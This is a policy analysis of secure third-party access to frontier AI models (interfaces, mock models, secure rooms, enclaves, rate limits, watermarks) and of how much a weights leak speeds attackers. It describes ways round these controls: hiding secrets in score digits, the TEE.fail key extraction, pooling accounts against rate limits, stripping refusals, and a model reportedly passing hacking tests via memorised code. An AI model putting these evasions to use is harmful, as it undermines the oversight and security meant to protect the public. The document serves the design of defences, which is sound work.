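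1. The evaluator sends 2,000 prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use. The evaluator asks the service to train a *probe* on them, meaning a small program that makes predictions from activations, like the one Casper and colleagues would use to detect political pandering.
2. The developer's service checks that this is an approved type of analysis.
3. The model processes the prompts on the developer's machines, and the service trains the probe there.
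4. The evaluator receives one number, the share of new prompts that the probe classified correctly.

That number takes up a few bytes, but the activations used to compute it take up far more. The largest LLaMA model has 80 layers and an internal vector of 8,192 numbers. Saving the vector after every layer for one 1,000-token prompt, at two bytes per number, produces about 1.3 gigabytes. Doing this for a hundred such prompts takes about as much space as storing the model's weights.

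Bucknall and Trager think someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximate the weights "without significant difficulty", though they give no example. Returning only summaries avoids most of this risk but may still reveal something about the model's design. One researcher they interviewed thought a service could map what happens where inside a model without revealing the underlying values. Another thought such a service would inevitably reveal the number and size of the model's components.

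The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, already runs researchers' analyses on the internals of models as large as the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. This is good evidence that the method works on a large model. But anyone can download those weights, so the project hasn't had to keep them secret from its users.

The developer has to pay for the computing and maintain the service, and Bucknall and Trager warn that this may put companies off unless they benefit from the research. The evaluator can run only the analyses that the service supports. Of the papers Bucknall and Trager reviewed, none of the 25 on how models work internally relied solely on an API, compared with five of the 15 on evaluating models. Those papers are from 2023 or earlier, but they suggest that a basic interface is much more useful for testing what a model does than for finding out why.

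### Tests written on a mock model

OpenMined is a non-profit that makes PySyft, free software for studying data that its owner wants to keep private. Its *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a more flexible method. The auditor downloads a *mock*, a fake model with the same structure as the real one, uses it to write and debug a test, and sends the code to the developer. If the developer approves the code, a server runs it on the real model and the auditor downloads the result.

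OpenMined's example is a log of users' conversations with a model. For tests of a model's internals, the mock could be a small network with random weights, which would be worthless to a thief. But a mock that copied the real model's layout exactly would reveal the model's design.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial with Dailymotion, a French video site. Dailymotion gave outside researchers mock data, and the researchers wrote code to check whether the site's recommendation system favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion then reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the system didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, and they never saw the private data.

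*Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, by OpenMined and the AI research group EleutherAI, describes using the same software to look for harmful material in a language model's private training data. Neither trial gave anyone access to a model's weights, so the method has not yet been publicly tested on the internals of a large closed model.

The main danger is that the reviewer approves code that releases more than it should. For example, a dishonest auditor could hide a short secret, such as a detail of the model's design, in the last digits of scores. Stealing a whole model this way would be impractical. A 15-digit number can carry about six bytes, so a one-terabyte file would need more than 100 billion of them.

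The method's biggest drawback is probably that it is slow. If a developer takes three business days to review each piece of code, an evaluator with 20 business days gets six attempts. That may be enough for a fixed test, but not for the usual process of noticing something odd in an answer and immediately asking another question.

The developer can also refuse to answer a researcher's question. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments at the time they wrote, the owner could reject any question. They want laws that require companies to accept important research they would otherwise decline.

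### A secure room

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, in a post on the Alignment Forum, propose that auditors work in the kind of secure room that intelligence agencies use for secret documents. Auditors would hand over their phones and belongings at the door, then work with full access to the model. They couldn't bring in or take out paper or storage devices. A cheaper version is a locked-down laptop that connects only to the developer's research system and has no USB port, printer or connection for an external screen.

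American statistical agencies already use similar rooms for sensitive data. OpenMined describes how an approved researcher enters without electronic devices, works at a secure computer, submits code to an employee and leaves. The employee runs the code and sends the results only after a review. These rooms and the centres where governments examined Microsoft's and Huawei's code are useful precedents, but no developer seems to have published a trial of such a facility for outside evaluators of a leading model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) preferred evaluation at the developer's site but judged it unfeasible at the time.

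Volkov and colleagues expect secure rooms to be cost-effective but haven't calculated the cost. They don't know whether working in one would cut an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of two or even ten. A 20% loss would add five days to a 20-day evaluation, and a tenfold loss would stretch it to 200 days. The room would also have to suit the test. Studying activations at a terminal is fairly easy to arrange, but a trial with hundreds of users would need a lot of space.

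An auditor can still remember a design detail or a dangerous answer. But someone in another country who steals the auditor's password can't use it without also getting into the room. This is a considerable advantage over an ordinary interface.

Volkov and colleagues suggest putting rooms in universities and cities with many AI researchers, connected to enough computing power to run the models. If the terminal connects to the developer's servers, there is no extra copy. Running the model on the university's machines creates another copy, whose safety depends on the university.

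### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* means running software in a protected area of a computer, called a secure enclave, whose contents the machine's operator can't read. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip also computes a *hash* of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A test could work as follows:

1. The developer and evaluator agree on the exact program that will run the test and on what it may release.
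2. The enclave loads the program and sends both of them its hash, signed with a key that only a genuine chip should have. This proof is called *attestation*.
3. If the hash matches the agreed program, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the test and releases the agreed results.

The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on the answers. But the hardware guarantees only that the agreed program ran. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* points out that the hardware doesn't check what that program does. If the two sides approve code with a flaw that prints out the weights, the enclave will print them.

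OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) tried this with GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions. Beers and Toner report that the test took less than two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave. Anthropic could read the institute's code but not the questions, and each side could veto a computation.

Beers and Toner conclude that the basic research problems are solved and that developers can no longer treat security as a conclusive reason to refuse access. That seems too strong, because even the largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion weights and everything in the trial was already public. In the same year, Tlaie and Farrell still doubted that enclaves could handle models with many billions of weights.

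Tlaie has since helped to weaken that objection. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that he and Pour Demain, a Brussels policy think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The test also used the UK institute's software for copying out activations, so it went beyond asking the model questions.

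McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential computing made this work 33% to 38% slower, with a slowdown of 33.4% for GLM-5.1 in their detailed results. Without the inspection software, GLM-5.1 slowed by 6.7%. Encryption slows messages between the main processor and the graphics chips, and the inspection software requires far more of these messages because it turns off a shortcut that normally lets the graphics chips replay a recorded sequence of steps.

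The inspection software appears to slow a task much more than the encryption does. In one set of timings without confidential computing, a task took 0.445 seconds on its own and 1.567 seconds with the software. With both the software and confidential computing, it took 2.168 seconds. An evaluator would therefore need nearly five times as much machine time as for an ordinary run, and most of the increase comes from the way the software works.

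These figures come from the vendor, since McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which provided the enclave service. The test is useful evidence that the method can run on a very large model at a tolerable speed, but it didn't examine whether a determined attacker could get the weights out.

In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the keys Intel and AMD chips use for attestation. It requires physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can pass off a machine as a genuine enclave. The risk therefore depends on who owns the building where the enclave is kept. Outsiders would have little opportunity to carry out this kind of attack on the developer's premises, but anyone who can bribe a technician at a ministry's data centre could attempt it there.

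### Limiting what can leave

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The time needed to move a file is its size divided by the connection's speed. If each of GLM-5.1's 744 billion weights takes one byte, the file is 744 gigabytes.

An honest evaluator needs to take away much less data. If each of the 280,000 exchanges in the hypothetical evaluation above contains about four kilobytes of text, the total is about 1.1 gigabytes. The last column of the table uses the activations from 100 long prompts to the largest LLaMA model, which total about 131 gigabytes.

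| Outbound limit | Weights file | Text of the whole evaluation | Activations from 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 12 minutes | 1 second | 2 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 8.6 days | 19 minutes | 1.5 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 2.4 years | 31 hours | 152 days |

Under the strictest limit, a thief who used the connection continuously throughout a four-week evaluation would get about 3% of the weights. The limit would barely inconvenience an evaluator who needs only text, but one who wants raw activations would have to analyse them on the developer's machines, which the research interface allows.

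The limit must apply to the whole server. If ten accounts each had their own allowance of 10 kilobytes per second, a thief who controlled all ten could take the file in about three months. Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce that to about six weeks, with some loss of quality. The limit works best on a separate server for evaluations, because a public service may have to send a lot of text to its customers.

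A secure room takes the same idea further. Copying the file from a screen by hand would take more than 2,300 years at ten characters per second and one byte per character. A hidden camera would be much faster, so there is good reason to collect people's phones before they enter.

None of this prevents unauthorised use. A ten-kilobyte answer about making a weapon gets through the strictest limit in one second.

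### Marking each copy

When a developer does send out copies, it can mark each one by slightly changing a few weights. Suppose it picks 40 weights and moves each a little up or down. That gives 2<sup>40</sup> possible patterns, about a trillion, so every recipient can have a different one. If a copy appears online, the developer can compare those 40 weights with its records to see whose copy it was. In practice it would change many more weights, because further training alters them and can make the pattern harder to read.

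A watermark doesn't stop anyone from copying or running the file. Mistral's leaked model was watermarked, and people downloaded it anyway. Two recipients can also compare their copies, find where the files differ, and alter those parts. The developer has to see a copy to check it for a watermark, so watermarking doesn't help against a foreign intelligence service that keeps its stolen copy secret.

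Hurel and colleagues recommend a different kind of watermarking, which marks the text a model generates. It might help a developer show that somebody trained an imitation on the model's outputs, but it can't identify whose copy of the weights leaked.

### What remains of the objection

These designs can avoid creating another copy for someone to steal, but two of them do so only if an organisation that already has a copy runs the machines.

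| Design | Is there an extra copy of the weights? | What security now depends on | Work that becomes difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | No | The interface's code and the developer's staff | Analyses that the service doesn't support |
| Mock model | No | The people who review the code | Exploring a model by trial and error |
| Secure room | Not if the developer's servers run the model | Guards, searches and the developer's staff | Long projects and tests with many people |
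| Confidential computing | An encrypted one, if someone other than the developer hosts the enclave | The chipmaker, the host and the agreed program | Anything the two sides didn't agree beforehand |

Unauthorised use is harder to eliminate. A stolen login to a research interface lets an intruder ask a helpful-only model anything. The mock and enclave designs can prevent this if the approved program returns only scores, because the intruder then can't have a conversation with the model. But the same restriction also stops an honest evaluator from following up a surprising answer. A developer could reasonably use an enclave for a fixed set of secret biology questions and a secure room for open-ended work.

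The evaluator has to trust the developer as well. *Trust from afar* notes that API access alone doesn't let an evaluator check that the model answering is the one the company claims to serve. It tested whether carefully chosen questions could expose a substitute for GPT-2. One substitute passed a test that used repeated tokens but failed a single challenge that mixed different kinds of question. This is encouraging, but the method needs a trusted reference model for comparison, which an outside evaluator of a closed model usually doesn't have.

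Attestation could help here, because an enclave can compute a hash of the weights as well as the program. If the company later runs a file with the same hash in an enclave for its customers, an evaluator can confirm that it is the model they tested. The hash can't show that the company supplied the right file for testing.

An enclave might also ease the dispute over the Commission's power to have logging disabled, because the developer could confirm, without reading the Commission's questions, that only the approved program had run. The developer would still have to see the program, though OpenMined is working on ways to keep the program private too.

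These designs don't make every audit possible. Bucknall and Trager point out that an interface to a finished model doesn't help researchers who want to study how the main training produced its behaviour. They would need to train other versions for comparison, which would be very expensive. The designs also don't protect a regulator from suddenly losing access, which happened to the EU's cybersecurity agency with Mythos.

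## How much sooner malicious actors would have an equal model

A leaked model helps attackers only until they can get an equally good one some other way, usually by downloading an open-weight model. If someone leaks a closed model in January and another developer publishes an equal one in May, the leak gives attackers a model that good four months sooner.

How long malicious actors would wait for an equal open model depends on future releases, so nobody can measure it directly. Researchers instead look at the age of the closed models that today's best open models can match. If the best open model equals a closed model released four months ago, a closed model released today should have an open equal in about four months, provided open developers keep up the pace.

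### The gap in general ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Both estimates use an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. It counted the days since then and averaged the results.

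The estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This threshold is lenient. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average gap would be six months.

Epoch warns that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But people often run private tests through outside hosting companies, and according to the post, a host's version of an open model may perform worse than the original, which would exaggerate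 the gap.

A newer figure is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days on 3 December, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Several other leading open models were roughly two to six months behind when they came out. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which matters here because evaluators often test a model before its release.

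### The gap in hacking ability

An attacker cares more about particular abilities, such as hacking, than about a model's average ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking separately in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

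The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could do to those that take an expert. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

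AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. The networks also have no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't tune them for the tests. It warns that the results don't apply to other abilities, and it doesn't claim that open models will soon repeat the large jumps it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

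An open model can be nearly level overall and still be far behind at something dangerous. By Raschka's general measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on ExploitBench, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as a test of turning a given flaw into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored only 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

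Then in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and got complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. This is a single test, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to draw attention to the dangers of open models.

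A broader comparison gives a longer gap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an index built from about fifteen hacking tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used this index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Scores on these tests may also overstate the ability of a model that was trained on the software being tested. The evaluation company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had also found this in closed models, so it isn't clear whether memorization makes the gap look too small or too large.

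Lyptus Research instead measured models by the length of hacking task, in a human expert's time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by about 5.7 months on this measure. Lyptus also found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best closed models could handle hacking tasks about twice as long as the best open ones.

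| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

### Open base models and removable safeguards

If the stolen model is a base model, the closest substitute is an open base model, and several leading developers have published one. DeepSeek released the base version of V3 in December 2024, and Moonshot and Z.ai did the same with Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 in July 2025. OpenAI released only the finished assistant versions of its gpt-oss models that August. It is less clear whether anyone can download base versions of the strongest open models of 2026. Epoch's index gives the Kimi K2 of July 2025 about 141 points and GPT-5.5 Pro, from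 April 2026, about 159, so the newest closed base model a thief could steal might be much stronger than the best open one.

This matters less than it seems, because an attacker who wants a model that doesn't refuse can remove the refusals from an open assistant, which AISI agrees is often easy. Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and found that it could still do most of its normal work. Some open models have few refusals to remove. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once. Kimi K3 helped the British and American testers with attacks "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

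Leaving dangerous material out of the training is harder to undo. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data and exercises from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody outside the company had verified those figures, and the restricted model still beat its predecessor. But if other open developers follow Moonshot, attackers will wait longer for an open model that matches closed models at hacking than for one that matches them in general ability, and a leaked closed model will be more useful to them.

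### Turning the lag into expected time

In the invented example used earlier, giving copies to five outside holders raised the chance of losing a model within a year from 10% to 18.6%. Multiplying the extra 8.6 percentage points by the lead gives the *expected acceleration*, meaning the average time the extra copies save attackers. Four months is about 122 days, so the result is

0.086 × 122 ≈ 10.5 days

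With a twelve-month lead it is about 31 days. The table applies the same calculation to some of the other arrangements in that example.

| What the developer adds | Added chance of theft or leak | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five holders of copies | 8.6 points | 10 days | 18 days | 31 days |
| The same, with one careless holder | 19.4 points | 24 days | 41 days | 71 days |
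| Five holders for one month only | 0.8 points | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days |
| Five evaluators using an interface | 0.2 points | 6 hours | 10 hours | 18 hours |

For a model already on sale, these figures are upper limits, because they assume that the leak happens on the day of release. If the leak were instead equally likely on any day of the model's first year, and the model's lead over open models were four months, two-thirds of leaks would come after an equally capable open model had appeared and would save attackers no time. The rest would save two months on average, so the expected acceleration from five copies would fall to less than two days.

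If the holders receive the model a month before its release and it is stolen or leaked immediately, attackers would have an equal model five months sooner than otherwise, and the expected acceleration rises to about 13 days.

The calculation gives some support to people who think open models have made the argument pointless. Uren (2026) says in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand is right to tell organisations to prepare, because "the genie is out of the bottle". A test summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives this view some support. GLM-5.3, an open model that nobody had to steal, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

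But a few months can be valuable to defenders. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for them, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks open models help defenders too, since a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, his reason is that hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. If he is right, a leak that deprives hospitals of four months of preparation is serious even though open models would have caught up eventually.

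### What the average hides

In the example, attackers get the model ten days sooner on average, but more than nine times out of ten the extra copies make no difference, and in the remaining cases attackers get it up to four months early. The average is a fair summary only if a four-month head start does about twelve times as much harm as a ten-day one. If most of the harm requires a long head start, perhaps because an attack takes months to prepare, the average understates the risk.

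It also treats all models alike. Suppose that one closed model in 20 has a dangerous ability that open models won't match for two years, and that the other 19 have a lead of four months. The average lead is then five months, and the expected acceleration from five copies is about 13 days, only slightly more than before. Yet that one model accounts for nearly a quarter of the lost time, and probably for a much larger share of the harm. The people deciding who may hold a copy should therefore consider the particular model. But they may need the evaluation to find out whether it has such an ability, which is a good reason to start with access through an interface.

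The lead may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Mozilla estimated in September that open models lagged by three to six months. It also reports that Chinese models, many of them open, could now fall up to nine months behind, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made distillation harder. With a nine-month lead, the expected acceleration from five copies would be about 24 days. The forecast could be wrong, since the industry has surprised people before and AISI's figures for hacking had shown the lead shrinking. But a government writing a law that will last for years can't assume that the lead will stay at four months.

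Secret theft by a state is the hardest case to fit into the calculation. Defenders know their preparation time has ended when a hobbyist posts a model on the internet, but if an intelligence service secretly takes the same file, defenders continue to plan as though they had months left. The calculation also covers the theft of only one model. A spy with lasting access at a ministry could take each new version as it arrived, and the state would have the latest model for as long as that access lasted, instead of getting one model four months early.

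### Who could use a stolen copy

Developers don't usually publish the size of their closed models, but open models are a rough guide to the hardware a thief would need. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and a computer has to keep them all in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 chips. In practice, a thief would need three servers with eight chips each. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, an invented but plausible price, the 24 chips cost about $52,000 a month.

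A large state can easily afford to run a stolen model in its own data centre, where no outsider sees the prompts, and to employ people to retrain it or learn from its design. How much time the theft saves depends on which models the state already has. China's government could presumably use the best models from Chinese companies, including unpublished ones, so stealing an American model might save it only a few months. A state with no AI industry would otherwise have to wait for an equally capable open model.

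A well-funded criminal group could also afford the rent, since four months comes to about $208,000 and RAND's researchers assumed a criminal syndicate could spend $1 million. But the group would need engineers to keep the model running, and the rental company might notice what it was hosting. The group could also use open models cheaply. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The group would probably bother with a stolen model only if the model could do something profitable that open ones couldn't, or if the group could sell access to other criminals.

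The file would be almost useless to an individual, because a gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold only about 1% of Kimi K3. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the best models of the day within a year, so a person working at home might wait about that long for an equal model. A leak wouldn't shorten that wait much unless someone else ran the large model for them or used it to train a smaller one.

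A stolen login avoids all of this, because the model runs on the developer's machines. It may also give access to a helpful-only version, and the intruder can start immediately. In one test that Kumari describes, Anthropic's researchers used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to build a working attack from known browser flaws. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of model time, and would have cost $20.40. An intruder could do something similar with an evaluator's account in a day.

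In the earlier invented figures, five evaluators using an interface had a 9.6% chance of losing at least one login in a year. If an intruder can use a stolen login for two weeks, that gives an average of about 1.3 days of use a year. For a state, this is far less than the ten days it might gain from five outside copies, and using the login would leave records. For a person with a laptop, 1.3 days with a model that refuses nothing would be more useful than a 2.8-terabyte file that won't run.
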